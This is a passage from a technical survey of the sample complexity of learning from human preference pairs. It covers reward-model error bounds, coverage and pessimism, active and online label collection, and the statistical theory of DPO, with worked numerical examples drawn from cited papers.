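Here f and g are any two rewards in the class, and Δf is the margin that f gives to a pair. The variance is computed within each prompt, then averaged over prompts. When λ is low, at least two rewards in the class nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ on the responses used for testing. The labels then provide little information about which of these rewards is right, even though choosing the wrong one would cause errors on the test responses.

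For separate items tested uniformly, λ is the number of items times the spectral gap of the graph. In the 11-item example, λ is 2.2 when all pairs are compared, 1.1 for the star, and 0.09 for the chain. For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how features vary in the training pairs with how they vary in the test responses.

The first theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. It also assumes that preferred and dispreferred responses come independently from two distributions whose ratio is exp(reward). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

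mean squared error on test pairs ≤ c/(λγ) · [complexity + log(1 + exp(R)) · √(log(2/δ)/n)]

The complexity term, known as Rademacher complexity, measures how well rewards in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the pairs. For linear rewards with the caps described earlier, it is at most R/√n for any d. If a network is flexible enough to match any pattern of signs, the term does not shrink as n grows, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

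Unlike the lemma for linear rewards, this theorem covers pairs that nobody compared, but its error shrinks more slowly. The squared error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. The difference comes from how the two proofs treat noise. Zhu and colleagues bound the slope at the true weights, which leads to γe²/2 ≤ g·e, and one e cancels. Pukdee and colleagues bound h, the largest discrepancy between a reward's average loss on the dataset and on fresh data. This leads to γe²/2 ≤ 2h, where no e cancels, which explains both the slower rate and the single power of γ.

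Because λ is a minimum, the guarantee can also exaggerate the difference between two datasets. In the 11-item example, λ is about 25 times lower for the chain than for all pairs, but the chain's mean squared error over all pairs is only four times higher. λ depends only on the rewards that are hardest to tell apart. In a chain, these are rewards whose difference changes gradually from one end to the other.

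The second theorem turns the error into accuracy against the true order, using the rule that an error smaller than the gap cannot reverse a pair. For any threshold t, the rule covers every pair whose true gap is at least t and whose error is less than t. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (mean squared error)/t² of pairs can have errors of t or more. Therefore

accuracy ≥ share of pairs with a gap of at least t − (mean squared error)/t²

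and the best guarantee comes from the t that makes the right-hand side largest. Pukdee and colleagues then replace the mean squared error with its bound from the first theorem.

Suppose the mean squared error over the six sunset pairs is 0.04. With t = 0.5, every pair has a large enough gap, and at most 0.04/0.25 = 16% can have too large an error, so accuracy is at least 84%. With t = 1, the error term falls to 4%, but only four of the six pairs have a large enough gap, so the guaranteed accuracy drops to 63%. Large gaps help as long as the comparisons keep the error low, which is hard because large gaps also reduce γ.

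Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity in the same 16-item simulation they had used to study the size of the gaps. They kept the true reward fixed and varied how often the dispreferred response had a high or low reward. Choosing almost only very good or very bad responses made connectivity low. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

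In a further experiment, they chose the distribution of dispreferred responses to maximize connectivity and multiplied the true rewards by different factors. Connectivity was higher than with uniform sampling in every case, but accuracy improved only when the rewards were far apart. Otherwise, the small gaps between rewards limited accuracy. Choosing the distribution this way also requires the true rewards, which a developer does not have.

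### When only a few features matter

The d/n rate applies when any of the d weights may matter. If labelers respond to only a few features, fewer labels can be enough. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that at most s of the weights, not known in advance, are nonzero. The best achievable squared error on the compared pairs is then of order s log(d/s)/n. The logarithm appears because the relevant features have to be found among d candidates.

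When 100 of 2,048 features matter, s log(d/s) is about 300. If the constants were the same, a developer would need about a seventh as many labels as without sparsity.

The estimator that reaches this rate exactly is impractical because it fits a separate model to every possible set of s features. Yao and colleagues therefore also analyse a standard substitute, the ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the developer does not need to know s.

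| Estimator | Order of the squared error | Condition on the compared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, all features | d/n | None |
| Search over all sets of s features | s log(d/s)/n | Small sets of features are not redundant |
| ℓ1 penalty, slow rate | √(s log d / n) | None |
| ℓ1 penalty, fast rate | s log d / n | Weight errors concentrated on a few features remain clearly visible |

Strongly correlated features can violate the condition for the fast rate, because it is then hard to tell from the data which feature should get the weight. The slow rate still holds, but it is better than d/n only for small datasets, up to about 5,500 labels with 100 relevant features out of 2,048, ignoring constants.

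In simulations with 100 features, the ℓ1 penalty gave smaller errors than plain maximum likelihood. Its advantage was greatest when few weights mattered and labels were scarce.

Yao and colleagues then trained reward models on human preference data. In the experiment closest to the theory, they froze the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and trained only a final layer with 2,048 inputs. They set the penalty's strength by the theory's 1/√n rule, without tuning it. Accuracy on held-out pairs improved by at least 3%, and the penalised model did better at every dataset size tested. When they trained all the layers of Llama and of the much smaller Pythia-70M, penalising only the last layer improved accuracy by 0.9% for both. The 0.9% figure comes from the best point on a curve fitted across penalty strengths, so this comparison favours the penalty more than the one with frozen layers does.

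These gains do not show that human preferences depend on only a few features. The baseline had no ℓ1 penalty, and the main experiments did not test whether another kind of penalty would have helped as much. With 800 labels and 2,048 weights, almost any constraint on the weights might reduce overfitting. The number of features selected also depended on the amount of data, with the share of nonzero weights on one dataset rising from about 4.5% with 800 labels to 7.5% with 3,200. The penalty weakens as the number of labels grows, so this increase is expected, and neither percentage is an estimate of how many features labelers use.

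## Which responses were compared, and who chose them

The error bounds for linear rewards apply to the kinds of pairs that labelers compared. But a policy is trained to produce the response with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the dataset. Coverage is how well the compared responses represent those the policy may later produce. When coverage is poor, a reward can fit the labels well and still give a bad response a high score.

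### An accurate reward that picks the wrong response

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with one prompt and four responses. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned score after one misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

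Labelers compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one comparison, which is between a₂ and a₃. Only that comparison depends on the first weight. Although a₃ is better by 1, a₂ wins with probability 27%. If a₂ wins, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the cap on θ allows. The last column shows the resulting scores when there are many labels overall.

A greedy policy, which always writes the top-scored response, now chooses a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 when n is large. The theorem's lower bound on this expected loss is 0.1 for every n above 1. The printed proof covers only n above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller n. The win for a₂ makes the first weight positive whenever a₁ wins at most 80% of its comparisons with a₂, and a higher share is too unlikely to bring the expected loss below 0.1.

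More labels don't help if the developer divides them in the same way. The problem also doesn't show up in the error on the compared pairs. With 10,000 labels, the root-mean-square error on those pairs is only about 0.03, even when the greedy policy makes the wrong choice.

### Putting a number on coverage

In a linear model, a simple inequality connects e, the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, with the error on any other response. The error in a response's score, relative to a fixed reference point v, is at most e·Λ, where

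Λ = √[(φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)]

Here φ is the response's feature vector or, for a policy, the average feature vector of the responses it generates. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs, where x is the difference between the two feature vectors in a pair. Λ is large when the response differs from v in a direction in which paired responses hardly differ from each other. Subtracting v doesn't change the reward gap between any two responses, but a poor choice of v can make Λ needlessly large, so Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

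In the four-response example, let v be the features of a₃. With 10,000 labels, Λ is 1 for a₄ and 100 for a₁, so if e is 0.03, the error bound is 0.03 for a₄ and 3 for a₁. The data cover a₄ well even though no labeler saw it, because comparing a₁ with a₂ isolates the one feature that a₄ has.

### Judging each policy by its worst plausible reward

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is called pessimism. It starts from a confidence set, which contains every weight vector that is close enough to the maximum likelihood estimate, by the error bound for the compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are in this set. For each policy, the method finds the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. With linear rewards, the calculation amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated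 reward:

pessimistic value = estimated value − (largest plausible e) · Λ

In the example, the pessimistic value of a₁ can't exceed its true reward of −0.9, because the true weights are among those considered. The same goes for a₂. The value of a₃ is 0 under any weights, so the method never chooses a₁ or a₂. It may choose a₃ at first, at a loss of 0.1, and it switches to a₄ once the data show that the second weight is positive.

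The guarantee, for data that determine every weight, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

reward lost ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)] · Λ*

where Λ* is the coverage number of the best policy and γ is the factor that shrinks exponentially with R. Coverage of other policies does not appear. To see why, note that the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic value, which in turn is at least as high as that of the best policy. So the loss can't exceed the amount by which the method undervalues the best policy. A greedy method has no such protection, because it may overvalue whatever it chooses. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. If the best policy is poorly covered but a decent one is well covered, the method does almost as well as the decent one.

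The earlier lower bound on the reward that any method's policy loses also grows with Λ. If the best policy's coverage number can be as high as Λ, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on its hardest problem, when d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ². Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same loss.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, one response is slightly better or worse than its main alternative, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve it. A method with too few of these comparisons has to guess which of the two is better. The rewards in these problems are small, so the lower bound matches the bound for pessimism in d, n and Λ but leaves open how the loss must depend on R.

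### Caution through the reference policy

Computing a confidence set for a neural network is impractical. Zhu and colleagues point to the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training as a substitute, since it keeps the policy near its starting point, where the data are more likely to cover its responses.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. A response that the reference policy almost never writes therefore stays rare, even if its score is mistakenly high. This protection weakens as β falls, because the limit rises from a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

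Staying near the reference policy is also a cruder form of caution than pessimism. Suppose the reference policy in the four-response example almost always writes a₁ or a₂, which would explain why labelers compared them so often. The penalty then keeps the trained policy on these two bad responses, while using the pessimistic estimate leads to a₄. If some other model wrote the compared responses, closeness to the reference is weak evidence of coverage.

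### Over-optimization when the source of the data is unknown

Over-optimization occurs when further training keeps improving the measured objective while the true quality of the responses falls. DPO is prone to it despite its built-in KL penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They measure coverage by

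C(π) = average over prompts of Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the compared responses. Suppose four responses to a prompt make up 40%, 40%, 19% and 1% of the data. A policy that always writes the most common one has C = 2.5, and a policy that always writes the rarest has C = 100. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, here 100, because training might end up at any of them. A pessimistic method needs only the value for the policy with which the developer compares it.

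Earlier variants of DPO achieved this but needed to know π_data, or at least a policy close to it. Developers often don't. The responses in UltraFeedback, for instance, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. PEPO, the new method, gets its caution from disagreement instead:

1. It splits the dataset into L separate parts.
2. It trains one DPO-style policy on each part, with a slightly altered loss that makes the learned margins more conservative.
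3. It gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

If one policy gives a response too high a probability by chance, the others are unlikely to do the same, so the response stays improbable. PEPO generates a response by sampling from one of the policies and accepting or rejecting the result, which takes longer the more the policies disagree.

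For P prompts with M possible responses each, and ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R, the loss in penalised reward against any policy π is at most of order

√[ C(π) · exp(R) · P · M² · log(1/δ) / n ]

The method doesn't require knowing π_data or C(π). But the theorem treats every prompt and response as a separate item, with no shared features. For a real language model, M would have to include every text the model could write, so the bound gives no useful figure. The bound also still contains the factor exp(R). Extending the result to general model classes is an open problem.

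The theory and the experiments also differ on L, the number of policies. The theorem calls for L of about 3.5 log(PM²/δ), which is 45 policies for 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05. In experiments on UltraFeedback, two or three were enough. DPO's win rate against its starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate peaked at 76%, compared with 71% and 70% for two earlier pessimistic variants. The theorem does not cover these runs, which used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. Adding policies made two of the models worse, because each policy then learned from less data.

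### Covering steps instead of whole responses

A long response can be missing from the data even if every step in it appears there. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the learned policy is twice as likely as the data source to take each correct step. The policy is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole sequence, and a bound that depends on coverage of whole responses grows by that factor.

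In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) replace this factor with one based on single steps. Their step coverage is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the data source does. Moving from the data source to the new policy then multiplies the mean squared error in total reward by at most about H³ times the step coverage, where H is the number of steps. If the step coverage is 2, the limit is 16,000 for 20 steps. For ten steps it is 2,000, slightly worse than the 1,024 for whole responses.

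The proof must handle errors that cancel. A learned reward could be too high by 5 in the first half of a sequence and too low by 5 in the second, and the total would still be right. If many first halves lead to the same situation, each can be followed by any of the second halves that start there, so the totals can all be right only if the error is nearly the same for every first half, and likewise for every second half. Situations where the errors are not nearly the same must be rare in the data, and step coverage then ensures that they are rare under the new policy too.

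Jia and colleagues apply the result both to rewards fitted to preference pairs and to DPO, still with a factor exponential in the largest total reward. They acknowledge that the improvement mostly disappears for ordinary language models, which write token by token, because the situation at each step is the entire text so far. Two different beginnings never lead to the same situation, so covering the last step means covering the whole response. The result helps when different paths can lead to the same situation, as when a robot reaches the same position by several routes.

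### Choosing comparisons by their uncertainty

So far the dataset has been fixed. A developer who can still choose what labelers see can use Λ as a guide and ask about the pairs that past comparisons cover worst. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), turns this into an algorithm called APO. In each round it considers every prompt and every pair of responses, and computes

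uncertainty = √[xᵀ H⁻¹ x]

Here x is again the difference in features, and H is the sum of the Fisher information from all earlier comparisons. Labelers judge the pair with the largest uncertainty, and the algorithm refits the reward before choosing the next pair. M-AUPO extends this kind of selection from pairs to larger sets of responses.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In one example, 10,000 prompts have two responses each. On all but one prompt, subtracting the worse response's features from the better one's gives (1, 0). On the odd prompt, it gives (−½, √3/2). The better response's true reward is 9.2 higher on every prompt. With 500 randomly chosen prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and all the labels favour the better response. The fitted reward then puts all its weight on the first feature and scores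 the wrong response higher on the odd prompt, at a loss of 9.2. APO would select that prompt by the second round.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one measures success. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its loss on the worst prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues average the loss over prompts, which puts the loss from this mistake below 0.001. The example therefore supports active selection mainly where a rare failure is serious. APO's loss on the worst prompt falls as 1/√n. The theorem assumes a linear reward, Bradley-Terry labels, and bounded features and weights, and its bound still contains the square root of a factor that can be exponential in the size of the rewards.

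### Planning all the comparisons in advance

Optimal design, an old branch of statistics, is a way to choose the comparisons before collecting any labels. A D-optimal design divides the labels among pairs to maximise the determinant of Σ, which also minimises the largest uncertainty over all pairs.

For the four sunset responses, the D-optimal plan divides the labels equally among the pairs A–B, A–D and B–D and never uses C. With equal numbers of labels on all six pairs, A–D has the largest error, and the variance of its estimated gap is 20.2/n. Under the D-optimal plan it is 15.3/n, so the same precision takes about a quarter fewer labels. But the plan is based only on features, so it can't account for a label on A–D being less informative than one on A–B because the gap is larger. APO can adjust for this as it learns.

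*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) applies optimal design to large collections. For pairs, its bound on the average squared error over all items is of order d²/n, ignoring logarithms, compared with d/n for the compared pairs alone. The extra factor of d comes from covering pairs that nobody compared. The paper's assumptions limit feature and weight vectors to length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds 2.

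The main obstacle is computation, since 10,000 items form 50 million pairs and far more sets of three or four. The algorithm therefore examines only a random sample of candidates at each step. On Nectar, a dataset of language-model responses, optimal design reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold.

### Learning online, against a stronger opponent

In online learning, the policy itself writes the responses that labelers compare, and it changes as the labels come in. Theorists usually measure its performance by regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds:

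regret = Σₜ (expected reward of the best policy − expected reward of the policy in round t)

A policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected loss equal to the total regret divided by T. If regret grows as √T, this loss falls as 1/√T, as in the offline bounds. If regret grows as log T, the loss falls almost as fast as 1/T.

Online learning also involves choosing which opponent to compare a new response with. Suppose one response has a reward of 5 and a better one has a reward of 6. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, they win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Against an opponent with a reward of 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 60 times as many labels with the weaker opponent as with the stronger one, because the logistic curve flattens when the reward gap is large. The same flattening is why exp(R) appears in the offline bounds.

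In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the exponential factor with SE-POPO, a method that improves the opponent in stages. At each stage the policy trains against a fixed opponent, initially the reference policy, and the trained policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. The training objective is the DPO loss plus a bonus for the predicted probability of beating the opponent, which encourages the policy to try responses that might win.

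At the end of a stage, the policy beats the opponent nearly as often as the best policy would. If the best policy is far ahead of the opponent, that means winning well over half the time, so the new policy's reward must be higher than the opponent's by at least a constant. After about R such stages the opponent is good enough for a different argument. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, then

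shortfall in reward ≤ 20R · (shortfall in win rate)

The conversion from win rates to rewards now costs a factor proportional to R instead of exp(R). In total, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of labels of order

d · R⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that each preference probability is linear in d known features, though an appendix relaxes the linearity. It also needs a small β and a best policy that is not too far from the reference in KL divergence, which is itself a coverage condition.

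The factor R⁷ is better than the exponential factor 1/γ² in the offline lemma only when R is large. Ignoring constants, at R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and 1/γ² is 22,600. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and 1/γ² is 485 million.

In practice the gain was small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human labelers. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for DPO repeated in rounds. A separate test supports the argument about opponents more directly. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when the current policy wrote both responses, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when the starting model wrote one of them.

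### When greedy sampling is enough

The failure of the greedy policy in the four-response example suggests that a learner must be cautious with fixed data and must explore when it can collect more. Wu and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty it can do without either. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. After the label arrives, the algorithm refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that would be best if the estimate were correct. Its regret is at most of order

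exp(1/β) · D · log(|𝓡|T/δ)

where D, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still surprise the learner.

Two consequences of the penalty explain the logarithm. First, no candidate policy makes any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference does, so responses from the reference cover all the candidates and the algorithm needs no special exploration. Second, the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error. For example, suppose the reference produces two responses equally often, the true gap between their rewards is 0.5, and β = 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.1 lowers the penalised reward by 0.0012, and overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.0045, about four times as much. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as log T. Without a penalty, the loss can be proportional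 to the error itself, which falls as 1/√t, so the total can grow as √T.

The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, with all rewards between 0 and 1. That range explains why Wu and colleagues can use the reference policy as an opponent while Chen and colleagues advise against it. Two responses' rewards can differ by at most 1, so the outcome of a comparison is uncertain even against a weak opponent.

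Regret here refers to the penalised reward, so the target is the best policy near the reference and not the best policy overall. This is why the result doesn't contradict the known √T lower bounds for learning without a penalty. The factor exp(1/β) matters too. A companion theorem for fixed data guarantees a penalised loss of at most ε with

n ≥ 6 · (1/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε

labels, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference and equals 1 if the reference wrote them all. For a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 20,000 labels at β = 1 and 13 trillion at β = 0.1. In small simulations at β = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with an exploration bonus, with slightly higher regret.

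### What each theorem asks of the labelers

| Result | Who chooses the pairs | When labelers are needed | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate, Zhu and colleagues | Nobody; the dataset is fixed | Once, before training | Average reward lost |
| PEPO, Barla and colleagues | Nobody; the dataset is fixed | Once, before training | Penalised reward lost |
| Optimal design, Thekumparampil and colleagues | The developer, from the features | Once, after planning | Error in the gaps between all items |
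| APO, Das and colleagues | The learner, by uncertainty | After every choice of pair | Reward lost on the worst prompt |
| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | The current policy and an earlier one | Throughout training | Average reward lost |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | The current policy and the reference | Throughout training | Penalised reward lost |

Offline theorems allow labelers to finish their work before training starts, but they require the data to cover a good policy, which a developer can't fully check without knowing which policies are good. Online theorems relax this requirement but assume that labelers are available to judge new responses after every update and apply the same underlying reward throughout. Human labelers rarely work that way, so Das and colleagues built a version of APO that requests labels in batches, and Chen and colleagues updated their policy only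 three times. Optimal design falls between the two approaches, since the developer chooses the pairs but can send them all to labelers at once.

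## Training a policy directly on pairs

DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, using β log(π/π₀) as the reward. The number of labels it needs depends on how well it predicts new pairs, which is hard to judge from its success on the training pairs.

### Fitting old pairs and predicting new ones

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 pairs by tossing a coin and fits a linear model with 1,280 features to them. Let xᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's in pair i. If the 1,000 difference vectors are linearly independent, which is typical when features outnumber pairs, some θ satisfies θ·xᵢ = 1 for every pair. The model then orders every training pair as labelled, but on average it gets only half of new coin-toss labels right. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, so it can memorise far more labels.

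Perfect training accuracy therefore shows that the model was flexible and that the optimiser worked. Sample complexity concerns new pairs, and there the labels must contain a pattern that the model can pick up. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills and colleagues bound the excess logistic risk on new pairs by three terms, for neural networks whose scores have a fixed cap:

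- an approximation error, which a larger network can make as small as desired;
- a triangle-curl term, which stays the same for any network because it measures how far the preferences are from fitting a single reward;
- an estimation error, which comes from having only n labels.

Only the last of these concerns sample complexity. The calibration inequality described earlier then converts the total into an accuracy guarantee.

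### Two routes, two dimensions

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare DPO with the two-stage route of fitting a reward and then optimising a policy. They assume Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in d_R features, and log-linear policies, which make the log-probability of a response linear in d_P features, up to a normalising constant. They also assume that an optimiser finds the exact solution of each training problem. Leaving out coverage numbers, constants and logarithms, the reward lost is of order

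two-stage: √(d_R/n) + β · KL

DPO: d_P/(βn) + β · KL

where KL is the divergence of the best policy from the reference. The last term is the cost of the penalty, which holds the policy back even when the data are unlimited. The two-stage route can remove it by setting β to 0. DPO can't, because its other term would become infinite. The table shows the trade-off for d_P = 100, n = 10,000 and a KL of 1.

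| β | Error from limited data, d_P/(βn) | Cost of the penalty, β · KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The best β is of order √(d_P/n), and with that choice DPO's total is also of order √(d_P/n). Both routes then need four times as many labels to halve the loss, and they differ mainly in whether d_R or d_P appears in the bound. The DPO theorem requires policy features that can express the reward, so d_P is normally at least as large as d_R. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be greatest in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward may require a complicated policy.

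At a fixed β, DPO's error from limited data falls as 1/n, while the two-stage route's falls as 1/√n. Nika and colleagues suggest that DPO therefore does better when n is large, but the faster rate comes from the penalty. DPO is a logistic regression on β times the policy's weights, so with n pairs the learned margins have a squared error of order d_P/n. Dividing the margins by β gives log-probabilities with a squared error of order d_P/(β²n). The penalised reward that a policy loses is exactly β times its KL divergence from the penalised optimum. For small errors, that divergence is proportional to the squared error in the log-probabilities, so the lost reward is of order d_P/(βn).

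The same calculation gives d_R/(βn) for a policy built from a learned reward, because π₀ · exp(r/β) also divides errors in r by β. Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed data, covered in the previous section, has the same 1/n rate for a two-stage method, though with a factor exponential in 1/β. So a large dataset is not in itself a reason to prefer DPO.

Exact optimisation is also a generous assumption. For plain gradient descent, Nika and colleagues prove that the remaining optimisation error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per step when fitting a reward and 1 − β/n when running DPO. With 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1, these rates guarantee that the error falls by a factor of e after about 10,000 steps for the reward model and 100,000 steps for DPO.

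### When the reward doesn't fit the features

If no linear reward is exactly right, the bound for the two-stage route gains a term that more labels can't remove. When the best linear reward is off by up to 0.1 on some response, that term is 0.2. DPO's bound gains the smaller of the same 0.2 and a multiple of

β · KL(best log-linear policy, penalised optimum)

Nika and colleagues point out that choosing β of order 1/√n makes this second quantity vanish as n grows, provided the divergence stays bounded. That condition can fail, because the penalised optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β falls, and the divergence can then grow as fast as 1/β. By the identity above, the product of β and the divergence is the penalised reward that the best log-linear policy loses. It vanishes only if log-linear policies can come close to the best policy overall.

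Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They find that, with unlimited data, the two-stage route does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too small, and the reverse holds when only the reward class is too small.

They also find a gap between the two routes when both classes are adequate. In a task they constructed, only s of the reward's d weights are nonzero. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner that searches for a sparse solution achieves about s log d/n. With d = 2,048 and s = 10, the reward learner's error is 27 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because its training can distort the reward's structure, so the policy's weights need not be sparse even when the reward's are. The two-stage route benefits only if it exploits the sparsity.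 With the ℓ1 penalty described earlier, its guaranteed error is √(s log d/n).

The bounds for DPO-style training from Barla and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, covered in the previous section, concern coverage.

### A guarantee after a limited number of steps

Developers usually stop DPO after a few passes through the data, long before the loss reaches its minimum. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) prove a guarantee for this kind of short training by tracking how each pair's margin changes during training.

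Their data come in clusters. Each of V values, such as risk aversion, has one cluster of prompts that express it and another that express its opposite. A typical prompt asks whether the model would say "I prefer to play it safe". Within a cluster, the preferred and dispreferred answers are always the same two tokens. The model represents each prompt as a vector, which the theory takes to be the sum of three parts:

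- a component that all prompts share, with length between ¼ and ½;
- a component of length 1 that points along the value's own direction, or against it for the opposite cluster, with the directions of different values at right angles;
- a small amount of random noise.

Training changes only the last layer. The margin of pair j then grows at a rate proportional to

β² · average over pairs i of [σ(−marginᵢ) · (overlap in answers) · (similarity of prompts)]

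The overlap is 2 if the two pairs have the same preferred and dispreferred tokens, −2 if the tokens are reversed, and 0 if they have none in common. The similarity is the inner product of the two prompt vectors. Prompts from opposite clusters of one value have reversed answers and nearly opposite vectors, so the two minus signs cancel and training on either cluster increases the other's margins. Training on one value barely affects the margins of the others. Each value therefore gets about 1/V of the total update, and its margins grow about V times more slowly than if it were trained alone.

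Im and Li stop the clock at a time proportional to V/β². By then, with high probability, every training margin is between 0.027 and 1.1, so the model orders all the training pairs correctly. New prompts from the same clusters behave much like the training prompts. With m examples per cluster,

share of new pairs in the wrong order ≤ 2V · m² · exp(−m/45)

The exponential has to outweigh the factor V, so m grows with log V. Solving for an error of 5% gives the figures below.

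| Number of values V | Examples per cluster m | Total pairs, 2Vm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

The row for ten values matches Im and Li's figure of more than 875 examples. They call these samples per value, but each value has two clusters, so the formula implies about 1,760 per value.

The numbers are not a guide to how much data to collect. The theorem holds with probability at least

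1 − 8V · m^(9/4) · exp(−min(c√m/5, m^(3/4)/256))

and for ten values this stays below zero until m is at least about 160,000, whatever the constant c. At 880 examples per cluster, then, the theorem guarantees nothing. The result is also only an upper bound. Im and Li write that the number of samples per value must grow logarithmically, but the proof shows that logarithmic growth is enough, not that it is necessary.

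The assumptions on the data also make the problem easy. They limit the typical length of the noise to 7% of the distance between a cluster's centre and the midpoint of its pair. In clusters that tight, one example from each side would reveal the value's direction almost exactly, so the figure of hundreds of examples probably comes from the proof technique. No answer token may appear more than four times across all the values, which rules out ten values that are all answered with "Yes" or "No". For answers longer than one token, Im and Li work out how the margins change but prove no guarantee.

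Im and Li's experiments support their claims about the geometry and the speed of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for statements from different personas had a large shared component, and what remained after subtracting it was nearly orthogonal. When they ran DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, the margins grew more slowly with more personas, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model. After full training of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear function of V explained 95% to 99% of the variation in test error. These runs measure how far training gets in a given number of steps, but they don't test whether the examples needed per value grow with log V.

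"Diverse values" here means many separate topics on which all labelers agree. Disagreement between people is a harder problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that a direct loss can lead to the optimal policy when every type of user gives full feedback, but no direct loss that does so is sample-efficient.

### What the margin leaves free

All the guarantees about new pairs concern the learned margin, which depends only on how much training has changed the odds between two responses. Suppose both responses in a pair have a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy, and β = 0.1. The three outcomes below all have a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05.

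| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin | Change in the preferred response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 → −85 | −100 → −115 | 3 | 3.3 million times higher |
| −100 → −100 | −100 → −130 | 3 | None |
| −100 → −120 | −100 → −150 | 3 | 485 million times lower |

In the last row, the margin is 0.1 × (−20) − 0.1 × (−50) = −2 + 5 = 3. This gives a low DPO loss, even though the preferred response has become e²⁰ times less likely. In a 100-token response, the average token probability (the geometric mean) only has to fall from 37% to 30% for this to happen.

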